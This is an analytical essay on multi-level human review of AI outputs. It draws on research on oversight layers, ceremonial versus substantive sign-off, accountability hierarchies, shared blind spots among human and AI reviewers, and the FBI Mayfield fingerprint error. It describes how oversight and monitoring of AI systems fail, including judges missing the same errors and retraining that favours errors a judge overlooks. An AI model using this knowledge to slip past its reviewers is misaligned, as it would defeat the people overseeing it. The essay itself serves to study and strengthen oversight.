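# Multi-level human review of AI outputs, and whether overseers can assess what they review

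## What multi-level review of AI outputs is

In multi-level review, one person checks an output and other people then review that check. Organisations relied on it long before they had AI systems, and now apply it to the text, predictions and decisions those systems produce. They do so partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act require people to oversee high-risk systems, and partly because companies and public bodies already make decisions in hierarchies. The position paper *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight* argues that hierarchical teams often make the decisions in education, benefits and child welfare. It is objecting to much of the writing on AI oversight, which describes a single person "in the loop" who sees each output before it takes effect.

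Suppose a drug company uses an AI system to draft a safety report on one of its medicines. The system analyzes trial data and doctors' reports of side effects, then writes an eighty-page draft concluding that the medicine does not raise the risk of liver injury. A statistician checks the draft and writes notes. The head of her department reviews the notes and writes a one-page summary. The board approves the report based on that summary. Each of these three reviews is a level, and the lowest is the statistician's, because she reads the AI's output itself.

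| Level | Reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer takes from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statistician | The draft, the data, the calculations | No earlier review; only the draft's own account of its methods |
| 2 | Department head | The statistician's notes, and the draft if he opens it | That she ran the checks she lists, and that whatever she left unflagged is sound |
| 3 | Board | The one-page summary | That the head read the notes properly and the statistician read the draft properly |

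The head reviews the statistician directly. The board reviews the head directly and the statistician only indirectly, through him.

Suppose the system's draft wrongly counts all patients who left the trial early as having no liver injury. Nobody followed these patients up, so their outcomes are unknown and the draft's injury rate may be too low. The statistician can find the error by checking how the draft handles dropouts. If she doesn't check, her notes won't mention them. The head could still catch the error by asking about dropouts, but that takes some knowledge of trials, and nothing in the notes would give the head a reason to suspect a problem. The board has almost no way to find it.

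Real review chains sometimes give the upper levels more information. The FDA's *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2016), the American drug regulator's internal procedure for ruling on new medicines, describes a long chain that involves no AI. Specialists in biostatistics and other disciplines write primary reviews, and a team leader for each discipline signs off on them. A cross-discipline team leader then writes a further review, and the division director writes another after discussing the decision with the reviewers. For some applications, an office director adds a final review explaining why they agree or disagree with the reviewers below. All these reviews go up in one file, so the person who signs the final letter can read the biostatistician's own review. The board in the drug-safety example would at least have to ask for the equivalent pages.

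### Four arrangements that people call "layers"

People use "layers of review" to mean at least four different things, and an organisation that has one can easily believe it has another.

The simplest form is re-reading, in which a second statistician gets the same eighty pages and the same data. She needs nothing from the first statistician, and her review is blind if the company doesn't show her the first one's findings. Both work at level one because each reviews the draft and neither reviews the other's review. How much the company gains from the second reading depends on whether the two statisticians tend to overlook the same things.

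The department head has a different job, which is to review the first reviewer's judgement. This is multi-level review in the strict sense. He asks whether the statistician chose sensible checks and whether her conclusions follow from them, and he depends on her for nearly all the facts.

Under escalation, only doubtful cases go to a senior reviewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeping human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. The senior reviewer may then see a case in full detail, which the department head does not, but sees only cases that a person or system at a lower level marked as doubtful, so confident mistakes are not escalated. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability in language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues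 (2026) note this weakness in filters that sort outputs by the system's own uncertainty. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) concludes from an exploratory experiment on routing that appointing competent reviewers is not enough, because oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them. The experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewer's decisions, so it is evidence about what reviewers see, not about how well they judge it.

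Monitoring aggregate results does not involve reviewing individual cases. Someone at the drug company might track how many corrections the statisticians make per report each month. That person could notice that the drafts have got worse since a software update, but would not notice the dropout error in one report unless the same error recurred and changed a tracked number. They would also miss what the statisticians miss, because a low correction rate is as consistent with inattentive statisticians as with good drafts.

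Any of these can run on every output or on a sample. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who says that some checks happen only when an affected person asks for one.

### The task layer and the oversight layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "layer" in yet another way, and is probably the most careful account of how the parts of oversight relate to each other. It came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which people monitor the system and intervene when needed. It also calls oversight distributed, since an operator may watch single outputs while a domain expert looks at borderline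 cases and developers follow the system's behaviour over time.

Their architecture starts with two layers. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any users, and the surrounding rules and procedures. The oversight layer is for monitoring this work and has its own goals, staff, procedures and, optionally, software. The overseers watch the AI system and its users together, since either can cause a bad outcome.

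Their worked example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for fresh bleeding (acute haemorrhage) in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the scan and the tool's flags, then decides what to do. The main dangers are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and an unnecessary intervention. All of this belongs to the task layer. The oversight layer consists of a senior radiologist who audits decisions, a clinical safety officer who watches for decline in the tool's performance, software that records diagnoses for audit, and whatever time the hospital sets aside for oversight.

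Gaube and colleagues then split the oversight layer into at least three.

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Here it falls to the reporting radiologist, who has the scan, the tool's heatmaps and confidence scores, the patient's details and earlier scans, and who can override the tool on the spot.
- Systemic oversight looks across cases, weekly or monthly or after an incident. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers study alert rates, clusters of overrides and near-miss reports. They can have the model retrained, change the interface or suspend the tool.
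- Compliance oversight belongs to regulators and compliance officers. They compare audit findings and adverse-event reports with formal requirements, and they can order retraining or withdraw approval.

Overseers in all three layers follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They also pass flagged problems between layers. For example, a radiologist who keeps seeing the same false positive corrects the report in front of her and tells the safety officer, who reviews the pattern. A governance committee may then limit the tool to certain patient groups.

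The boxes in this scheme are roles, and one person can fill several. The radiologist is a user of the tool in the task layer and its overseer in the real-time layer. So "a human oversees the AI" may describe someone checking a conclusion she reached with the AI's help. When the group wrote down who did what in a hiring example, it also found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across the two overseers the organisation had formally designated.

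These layers of oversight are different from the levels of a review chain. All three apply to the task, but they differ in timescale and in what they can change. In the hospital, the senior radiologist who audits individual decisions re-judges the radiologist's call on a scan, so he is the closest counterpart to the department head at the drug company. The safety team studies override rates and does not re-judge individual scans. At the drug company, the statistician, the head and the board all provide real-time oversight, even if they take weeks, because each acts on a single report before it goes out. The company has no systemic oversight until somebody tracks errors across reports. An organisation can therefore have three levels of review but only one of the three kinds of oversight.

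Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, makes a simpler distinction between first-degree overseers, who can still change the decision, and second-degree overseers, who audit it afterwards, for example from system logs, and can only correct it. On a natural reading of that test, the board is a first-degree overseer. It has the most power to stop the report, but it has less material to base that decision on than any other reviewer.

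Gaube and colleagues tried their template in four domains and found that it helped people set out who was responsible for what. They did not measure whether overseers catch more errors when they follow it. They say that monitoring fails when overseers lack the right information or cannot interpret it.

### Detection rate, misses and false alarms

To say whether a reviewer catches errors, one has to count. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, a framework that psychologists use for any task in which people must pick out a signal from noise. Each item is either wrong or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it. That gives four outcomes. With invented figures for the statistician, over a year in which the drafts contain 1,000 statements and 50 of them are wrong:

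| | Wrong statements | Sound statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (caught) | 20 (false alarms) | 60 |
| Passed | 10 (misses) | 930 (correctly passed) | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Her detection rate, the share of errors she catches, is 40 / 50 = 80%. Her false alarm rate, the share of sound statements she flags, is 20 / 950, or about 2%.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two numbers. The statistician gets 970 of the 1,000 statements right, or 97%, but a colleague who passes everything unread gets 95% right while detecting no errors. The detection rate alone is also misleading, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging every statement. Reviewers who flag more statements tend to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. If the statistician became more cautious and flagged 200 statements, she might catch 45 errors and raise 155 false alarms. Whether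 catching five more errors is worth 135 more false alarms depends on how harmful a missed liver signal would be and how many hours the department has.

The department head gets the 60 flags from her notes and can dismiss some of the 20 that are false alarms. The ten misses are unmarked among the 940 passed statements. If he works only from the flags, he cannot reduce the number of misses, and he adds one each time he overrules a correct flag.

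In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors there are. One way around this is to plant known errors in the material and count how many the reviewers find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this for human overseers of AI agents.

### Substantive review and formal sign-off

A reviewer's signature records who is responsible for a decision. People also take it as evidence that someone examined the decision, but it is often unreliable evidence of that. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish "ceremonial" review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. The studies they surveyed repeatedly warn that review of each output turns into sign-off when reviewers have too much to read or when the output is fluent enough, as language model output usually is.

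*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight", meaning that the appearance of control remains without its operational substance. It proposes looking for signs of real reviewing power, such as the quality of overrides, the rate of escalation, and whether reviewers were able to change an outcome. It is a perspective article and does not measure how common the problem is. The last sign is useful to ask about because Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that a governance committee can exist and meet without any record that it ever changed a decision.

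A blunter test for the drug company's board is whether the summary page would look any different if the report were wrong. Once the statistician has missed the dropout error, the page would look the same, so the board's approval adds nothing to the chance of catching that error, however carefully its members read. They might still catch something else, such as a recommendation that contradicts what the company told a regulator last year. One signature can therefore be substantive about some matters and ceremonial about others, and a reader cannot tell which from the signature alone. Under the FDA procedure, a discipline team leader writes a secondary review only when disagreeing with the primary one, so agreement after a full re-analysis could leave the same mark in the file as agreement after a glance.

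Asking reviewers how confident they are does not help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. The participants were level-one reviewers, working directly with the output.

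We can therefore ask of any chain of review both whether it catches errors and whether its members can judge what they approve. The answers can differ. A chain may have a high detection rate because the statistician is excellent, even though the head and the board understand little of what they sign. A chain whose members are all experts may catch very little because each of them has twenty minutes to review eighty pages.

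## Why some reviewers must judge work outside their own expertise

The drug company could try to make its signatures more meaningful by letting people review only work they understand. A small firm where everyone trained as a biostatistician could do this. Bendor and Swistak (2024), in *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, prove that a firm with several kinds of specialist and one person in charge cannot, unless that person has mastered every specialty below. They write about government, especially how politicians and voters can hold expert officials to account. But their proofs depend only on who reviews whom and who knows what, so they also apply to a drug company.

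### Who reviews the last reviewer

Bendor and Swistak represent an organisation as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a person, and each arrow runs from a reviewer to someone they review. Nobody may review themselves, and the arrows must connect the whole organisation, since a group with no link to the rest would be a separate organisation. Any other pattern is allowed, so two people may review each other, and one person may have several reviewers.

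Theorem 1 is that no finite organisation can review all its members without creating a cycle, such as A reviewing B, B reviewing C and C reviewing A. If we start with the statistician and move to her reviewer, then to his reviewer, and so on, we must eventually reach either someone whom nobody reviews or someone we have already passed, because the company has a limited number of people.

At the drug company, the chain of review ends at the board. Adding an outside auditor would extend the chain by one step, but somebody would then have to review the auditor. An infinitely large organisation could avoid this problem by numbering its members and having each one review the member numbered just before. Bendor and Swistak also discuss a solution that monarchies have relied on, a perfect top reviewer who needs no review. With God as that reviewer, a king who answered to no one else could count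 as accountable.

The people at the top could instead review each other. In Bendor and Swistak's example, Caesar reviews Pompey, Pompey reviews Crassus and Crassus reviews Caesar. Everyone then has a reviewer, but the three can protect one another and nobody below can stop them. Bendor and Swistak call such a group an oligarchy, meaning the smallest group of two or more people who together review everyone else, directly or indirectly, while no outsider reviews any of them. One person in that position is an autocrat. Bendor and Swistak prove in Theorem 2 that an organisation has neither an autocrat nor an oligarchy exactly when a review cycle joins every pair of its members, meaning that a chain of reviews runs from each person in the pair to the other.

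Few drug companies would want to close the loop internally, since junior statisticians would have to review the board. Bendor and Swistak propose closing it outside the organisation. An army can keep its strict hierarchy if civilians review the generals and voters review the civilians. For the drug company, the regulator reviews the board, the legislature reviews the regulator, and voters, including the statistician, review the legislature. This protects any single report only indirectly, because hardly anyone in the loop beyond the regulator will ever learn how the draft handled dropouts.

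### When the reviewer lacks the specialty

Closing the loop this way also puts amateurs above experts. To study this, Bendor and Swistak give each person a set of specialties, which may be empty. A review has a Weberian tension if the person reviewed has at least one specialty that the direct reviewer lacks. They named it after the sociologist Max Weber, who described modern bureaucracy as both hierarchical and dependent on specialised knowledge. In their view, he explored the conflict between the two but did not resolve it.

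Theorem 3 covers the simplest case, in which each person has exactly one specialty. The organisation can then avoid Weberian tension only if everyone has the same specialty. The arrows connect everybody, so if there are two or more specialties, at least one arrow must join people with different specialties.

Theorem 4 allows each person any number of specialties but assumes an autocrat, meaning a single top reviewer. Such an organisation can avoid tension only if the top reviewer has mastered everyone else's specialties, because the required knowledge accumulates on the way up. To avoid tension, the head must know everything the statistician knows, and the board must know everything the head knows. In an ordinary hierarchy, the same condition applies within each department, because each has a single head.

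Bendor and Swistak think most modern organisations have no hope of meeting this condition. They assume that top-level expertise takes about ten years to acquire, so a person can master at most five fields in a fifty-year career. George Washington's first cabinet had four members and today's has 24, but presidents take office with roughly as many specialties as they did in 1800.

The later theorems cover arrangements without a single top reviewer. They use classes of specialists, where a class is a group in which, for any two members, some member knows everything that either of them knows. Theorem 5 states that a tension-free arrangement exists only if the classes cannot be split into two groups that share no people. For example, a junior biostatistician could have two reviewers who know everything the junior knows, one of whom also knows medicine and the other drug law. Neither reviewer can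 review the other without tension, and anyone placed above both would need to know all three fields.

Theorem 6 shows that this drawback is general. With more than one class, every tension-free organisation is an oligarchy of top specialists who don't answer to specialists from other classes. Nobody can therefore settle a dispute between the physician and the lawyer. Bendor and Swistak compare this to the Japanese army and navy in the Second World War, which never reconciled their different war aims. Having someone who can settle such disputes means accepting some tension. By Theorem 7, an organisation with c classes under one top reviewer has at least c − 1 tense reviews.

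### The drug company's chain, link by link

The model's points are individuals, so let the chair stand in for the board. Suppose the statistician specializes only in biostatistics, the head only in drug regulation, and the chair only in finance. That makes three classes of one person each, so Theorem 7 requires at least two tensions, and the chain has exactly two. Now suppose the company replaces the head with someone who knows both drug regulation and biostatistics.

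| Review | With the present head | With the more expert head |
|---|---|---|
| Head reviews statistician | Tension: he lacks biostatistics | No tension |
| Board reviews head | Tension: it lacks drug regulation | Tension: it lacks drug regulation and biostatistics |

The company is better off, because the new head can tell whether the statistician dealt properly with dropouts, and only one tense review remains. But the gap in biostatistics has moved up to the board, which now depends on the head for statistics as the old head depended on the statistician. The board is poorly placed to tell whether he knows the subject well or has forgotten most of it. To close the gap, the chair would have to learn both biostatistics and drug regulation, and would again lack the expertise needed if the company hired a toxicologist.

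The gap in expertise can also move to a lower level of the hierarchy. A president could avoid reviewing anyone with an unfamiliar specialty by appointing only fellow politicians to the cabinet, but the politician who runs the defence department would then have to review career officers. Bendor and Swistak give the example of Dick Cheney, though they place him under Reagan when he was George H. W. Bush's defence secretary. In the FDA's procedure, each discipline has its own team leader, so the first serious gap probably comes one step later, when the cross-discipline team leader must weigh all the reviews together.

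Bendor and Swistak remark in passing that the specialists under review may now be AI agents, and that the model can include such agents as members. They don't develop the point, but it can be applied to the drug company. If the drafting system is added to the original chain and credited with knowing biostatistics and liver medicine, the statistician's review of the draft becomes tense too, because she doesn't know liver medicine. The chain then has three tensions. Theorem 7's minimum is still two, since the system's knowledge includes the statistician's, but the chain can reach two only if the AI system reviews the statistician. Minimising tension is therefore the wrong goal for a chain meant to let people check a system that covers more fields than any of them.

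### How much the theorems establish

Bendor and Swistak regard the tension as permanent, "a hallmark of modern institutions rather than a problem to be solved". An organisation could remove it only by giving up specialised knowledge or leaving somebody unaccountable. The theorems follow from the definitions, so how worrying they are depends on how well the definitions fit real review.

Competence in the model is all-or-nothing. A head who once took a good course in trial statistics may know enough to ask about dropouts, but unless the course counts as a specialty, the model treats him the same as a head who has never seen a trial. The number of tensions also depends on how finely the fields are divided. The model allows subspecialties, so if biostatistics were split into survival analysis and missing data, two biostatisticians might then have a tense review. A tension can therefore mean anything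 from complete ignorance to being slightly out of practice with one method.

The model also compares people one pair at a time, so it doesn't account for reviewers pooling what they know. Suppose two directors review the more expert head, and one knows biostatistics while the other knows drug regulation. Together they cover all his specialties, yet the model counts two tensions. This is a serious omission, because organisations often handle specialisation by putting different experts on a committee. If at least two people in the company held each specialty, someone competent could check every part of the work. The other directors would still have to decide whether to believe the biostatistician when she objected and the head disagreed. So the claim that tension is permanent holds only in the weaker sense that some people will have to weigh expert opinions they could not have reached themselves.

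A tension also does not show that a review fails, because the model does not include errors or a detection rate. Bendor and Swistak say they gave up detail for generality. A tense review may go well if the reviewer has good information about results. They call a tension "easy" when such information exists and "hard" when it does not. They think it is easier to review the director of a veterans' hospital than the Secretary of State, because there is better information about the hospital's performance. They also prove that adding new specialties to an organisation never reduces the number of hard tensions.

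Harrison (2024), in *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs*, reports Bendor's view that baseball, drug development and technology have enough data for outsiders to judge experts by their record. That seems right for a drug company's work over a decade. Judging by record helps less with a single safety report, because the liver injuries that would prove the statistician wrong may not appear until the drug has been on sale for years. Bendor and Swistak are writing about performance reviews, which can wait for results, but the head has to approve or reject this report now.

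### Judging quality from visible effort

A reviewer who can't assess the work may look at how much effort went into it. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model this for an agency that writes regulations and an overseer, such as a court, that can only accept or reject them. The agency can improve a regulation through two kinds of effort, but the overseer sees only one. A court can see whether the agency compiled a detailed record and answered objections, for instance, but is much worse at judging whether the scientific analysis is sound. The overseer uses the visible effort to infer how much hidden effort the agency would choose to add, estimates the regulation's quality, and approves it if it seems better than no new regulation.

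In an invented example, the statistician is the agency and the head is the overseer. The statistician spends v days on visible work, such as documenting her checks, and h days on hidden work, such as thinking hard about what could be wrong with the data. The quality of her review is √v + √h. The burden of her effort, in the same units as quality, is (v + h)²/64, so each extra day is harder than the last. Left to herself, she would spend four days on each kind of work and produce a quality of 4.

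Now suppose the head accepts nothing below a quality of 4.87. Eight days of each kind of work would easily pass, at 5.66, but the head can't see the hidden days. He knows that after eight visible days she would find only a little over two hidden days worthwhile, so he would refuse. She has to spend fifteen days on visible work before he will approve, and she then does only one day of hidden work. Quality has risen from 4 to 4.87, but total effort has doubled and hidden work has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

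Both effects hold generally in the model. Whenever the overseer's standard changes the agency's behaviour without making it give up, quality is higher than it would be without oversight, but the agency does too much visible work and too little hidden work. If the standard is too high, the agency proposes nothing, even in some cases where a different mix of effort would have left both sides better off.

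Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson also find that the agency has no reason to hide its work, since it could satisfy the overseer with less effort if all of that effort were visible. They therefore favour more expert overseers and easier ways of showing the work over rules that compel disclosure. They doubt that expertise can solve the problem completely, because an overseer who hires experts must then oversee them. Extra layers of oversight also cost money and usually still leave some things that nobody can assess.

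Some of the model's assumptions favor the overseer. He knows exactly how effort turns into quality, and both sides agree on what would make the work better, even if they disagree on how good it has to be. Visible effort also takes as much work to produce as hidden effort. This last assumption is doubtful when an AI system prepares the work, because a language model can write forty pages of documented checks in minutes. The head could then infer very little from the length of the file about whether anyone had examined the dropouts.

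### Formal and real authority

The board may not even try to infer the quality of the report. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They observe that shareholders have limited control over the board, which top executives may dominate, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. In their theory, rubber-stamping can be sensible when the approver is uninformed.

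Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look identical at first. The superior learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Both can raise their chances by working harder. A superior who has learned the values picks the project she likes best. If she hasn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, since a blind choice could be disastrous and the recommendation is better for her on average than doing nothing. Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

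E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and α is the fraction of B she can expect from the subordinate's favourite.

If the board is informed in 10% of cases and the head in 80%, the board makes its own choice 10% of the time. The head's recommendation settles 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8). In the remaining 18%, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. The head therefore has real authority over most decisions, although the board has formal authority over all of them.

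Aghion and Tirole show that a superior investigates less when she has too many subordinates or too little time. They note that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. But when a superior investigates more, her subordinate may investigate less, because he expects her to overrule him and so has less to gain from finding a good project. For this reason, the best-run firms in their model keep superiors somewhat overloaded. This is poor guidance for a safety review, because looking for errors in a report is closer to monitoring than to searching for new projects. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their case from monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour.

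An ignorant superior can sometimes protect herself. In a variant of the model, one option would harm the superior, and the subordinate can show her verifiable evidence about it. She can then refuse to approve anything until she sees evidence that rules that option out. A board could likewise refuse to sign without a page showing what happened to every patient who left the trial, but only if it already knew to ask about those patients.

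In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who has learned nothing says so, and one who has learned something is never mistaken, so bad recommendations come only from a conflict of interest. The statistician who misses the dropout error has no such conflict and believes her review is sound. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why the board signs off than for estimating how many errors it approves.

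### Sending only the hard problems up

Hierarchies make more sense when the upper levels exist to solve problems that the lower levels can't. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, shows why a firm might organise itself this way. If it is hard to work out who can solve a given problem, production workers should learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the rarer or harder ones to specialists. That way, nobody has to know everything, and the firm doesn't waste its scarcest expertise on routine work. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, report that early empirical research has confirmed many of the theory's main implications. That research covers how firms organise production and how this affects the economy, so it doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch.

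At the drug company, the statistician would deal with ordinary dropouts herself. If a trial had lost 40% of its patients, she would pass it to a senior specialist in missing data. The specialist would understand the problem better than she did, whereas the head in the original chain understood it less well.

But the specialist only helps with the problem she is given, and doesn't review the work that the statistician kept. If she only sees hard cases, she has little reason to learn or keep up the routine parts of the job, and might review them poorly. As with any escalation, she also never sees a hard case that the statistician mistakes for an easy one. An AI system's draft can make that mistake more likely, because it may give the statistician a finished paragraph and a plausible injury rate for a trial with severe dropout problems.

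## How much each added level of review can catch

Bendor and Swistak's theorems show where a reviewer will lack expertise, but not whether the drug company should pay for another reviewer. Deciding that takes some arithmetic, and then evidence on whether its assumptions hold for real reviewers.

### The arithmetic of repeated checking

Suppose the company's AI system also answers doctors' questions about side effects. It writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers at every level read every answer before it goes out. If each level catches half of the errors that reach it, 50 remain after the first level, 25 after the second and 12.5 after the third. In general, if each level catches a fraction d of the errors that reach it, 100 × (1 − d)ⁿ errors remain after n levels.

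This assumes that the levels are independent, meaning that the errors the first reviewer missed are no harder for the second reviewer to catch than any others. Suppose instead that no reviewer can detect 30 of the 100 errors, perhaps because they come from a data source that reviewers can't open. If the first level still catches 50 errors, it catches 71% of the 70 detectable ones. A second level with the same ability catches 71% of the remaining 20, or about 14. About 36 errors remain after two levels and 32 after three, and further levels can never bring the number below 30.

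Adding a reviewer may also change how hard everyone works. One reviewer who catches 50% of 100 errors leaves 50. If adding a second makes both relax, so that each catches only 30%, then 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49 errors remain. The company pays a second person and sends out only one fewer wrong answer. If each of the two caught less than about 29%, they would leave more errors than the single reviewer did.

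| Errors left out of 100 | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent levels, each catching half | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 30 errors invisible to every level | 50 | 36 | 32 |
| Reviewers relax to 30% when others also check | 50 | 49 | 34 |

The two problems can occur together. If 30 errors are invisible and both reviewers also relax to 30%, two levels of review leave about 53 errors, so the company would have been better off with one level.

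A reviewer's detection rate on unreviewed answers is therefore a poor guide to what he adds as a second level of review. In the example with invisible errors, the department head would catch 50% of the errors in unreviewed answers, but only 29% of those the statistician missed. The company needs the second figure, and can measure it by planting errors and checking what share of the ones she misses he then finds. He would catch even fewer if he read only her flags and not the answers themselves.

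False alarms also accumulate. If each level wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers that reach it, and any flag stops an answer, three independent levels flag about 128 of the 900 sound answers. Most of these false alarms come from the second and third levels, which catch fewer errors than the first. The first level catches 50 errors and raises 45 false alarms, while the third catches 12.5 errors and raises 41. If 30 of the errors are invisible, the third level raises about ten false alarms for each error it catches. The company could reduce false alarms by stopping an answer only when two reviewers both flag it. Compared with letting either reviewer stop an answer, that would stop about two sound answers instead of 88, but only 25 wrong ones instead of 75.

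How much a company gains from another level of review therefore depends on which errors it catches that earlier levels missed. That depends on how often reviewers miss the same errors and how much effort they make when someone else is also checking.

### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Reviewers can share misses without ever speaking to each other, simply because some errors are harder to see than others. Let p be the chance that a statistician catches a particular error. Two equally able statisticians working separately both miss it with probability (1 − p)². Averaged over all the errors, this gives

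average of (1 − p)² = (1 − average p)² + variance of p

The first term on the right is the share of errors that two independent reviewers would both miss. A variance can't be negative, so two reviewers who find the same errors hard never catch more than independent reviewers would. In the example with 30 invisible errors, the first term accounts for 25 missed errors and the variance for almost 11 more.

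Reviewers who tend to miss different kinds of errors can catch more between them. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are statistical and 50 are medical. The statistician catches 80% of the statistical errors and 20% of the medical ones, for a total of 50. A physician with the opposite strengths also catches 50. After both have read the answers, 16 errors remain, compared with 34 if the company had hired a second statistician instead of the physician. The physician and the second statistician have the same overall detection rate, so the company can't choose between them on that figure alone.

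In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into scientific papers from eight fields and had AI review systems look for them. On the 24 papers that all six models reviewed, the best model caught 71.6% of the errors, and the six together caught 83.3%. The other five models therefore caught 41% of the errors the best one missed, which is a useful gain, but all six missed the remaining 16.7% of the inserted errors.

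Individually, the six models caught between 33% and 71.6% of the inserted errors. Together they caught 83.3%, but they would have caught more than 99% if their misses had been independent. Some of the insertions they missed may not have been errors, because when Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 insertions by hand, they judged two not to be real errors and five to be ambiguous. A language model also wrote the errors, which may have made them easier for other language models to find. The benchmark did not measure false alarms, which were the most common reason people voted a comment down when they used a public version of one of the systems.

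Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI reviewers with human ones. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' human reviews and from reviews of the same manuscripts by three AI models. Kim and colleagues then paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers and had another model judge whether they made the same point. The model judged that they did in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from two humans.

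The sevenfold gap probably exaggerates the difference. Kim and colleagues limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average, and longer lists produce many more pairs that don't match. A better comparison is the share of a human reviewer's points that AI reviewers also made. One AI reviewer made 27% of them, and three together made 46%. Three independent reviewers making 27% each would together have made 61%, so the second and third AI reviewers added a little over half of what independent ones would have.

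One AI reviewer on a human panel looks like a better use of AI than a panel of three AI reviewers. Two humans matched on about 3% of pairs and a human and an AI on about 5%, a difference that may well be chance. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing any human had written. The scientists judged 82% of those correct, though they less often rated them highly significant. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in reviews of papers from machine-learning conferences. Humans and AI systems commented on largely different paragraphs. Humans wrote 80% of the comments about a paper as a whole, such as complaints about its novelty, while the AI systems wrote most of the comments about experiments and mathematics.

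Little overlap can also mean that every reviewer misses a lot. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many fish a lake holds, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one statistician finds 40 errors in the answers, a second finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The first has caught 20 of the second's 50, or 40%. If she catches 40% of all errors, her 40 finds imply about 100 in total, of which the pair have found 70. The human reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study made only 26% of each other's points, so each may have raised about a quarter of the possible points. But the method fails when two statisticians have the same blind spots, which is when the company most needs it. Their lists will be similar, so they will conclude that they have found nearly everything.

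Shared blind spots are a particular worry when AI systems do the checking. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, consider an AI scribe that writes up a patient's visit but leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns. They cite a test of eight designs for AI judges (models that grade another system's output). The judges did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Adding judges may reduce mistakes that only one of them makes, but an error they all miss will pass whether they vote, deliberate or send uncertain cases to a specialist.

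Abou Mrad and colleagues also point out that shared errors can grow, because a team that keeps whichever version of the scribe scores best with the judge will favour versions whose errors the judge overlooks. The drug company would face a milder form of this problem if it retrained its system on the reviewers' corrections. If retraining halved the 70 visible errors and left the 30 invisible ones unchanged, the invisible share would rise from 30% to 46% of the total. Each level of review would then catch a smaller share of the errors, even though the reviewers were as good as before, and they would probably notice only that the answers had improved.

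### When the second reviewer knows the first one's answer

A second reviewer may also miss an error because the first told him there was none. The FBI learned this after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when it wrongly matched a fingerprint from the case to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The print belonged to a man named Daoud. An examiner found the match with the help of a computer search, a second examiner verified it, and the head of the unit examined it too. A court-appointed expert outside the FBI then agreed with them.

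If each examiner had a one-in-a-hundred chance of making this mistake, four independent examiners would all make it once in a hundred million cases. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated why all four made it in this case. An international panel of fingerprint experts had already told the FBI that knowledge of Green's conclusion "tainted" the later examinations, and had recommended blind verification. The outside expert also knew the conclusion. He later said that after he found eight matching details, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

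The Inspector General put more weight on how unusually alike the prints were. As many as ten small ridge details in the Madrid print matched both men's fingers in position and spacing, while the few published reports of lookalike prints had described at most eight or nine. The computer search had made such a coincidence more likely, because it compared the Madrid print with the fingerprints of more than 47 million people and returned the closest. When it didn't find the right person, it was likely to find people whose prints most resembled his. A panel member who had spent 14 years investigating complaints of mistaken identifications recalled 25 to 30 of them, all but one involving a candidate picked out by a computer.

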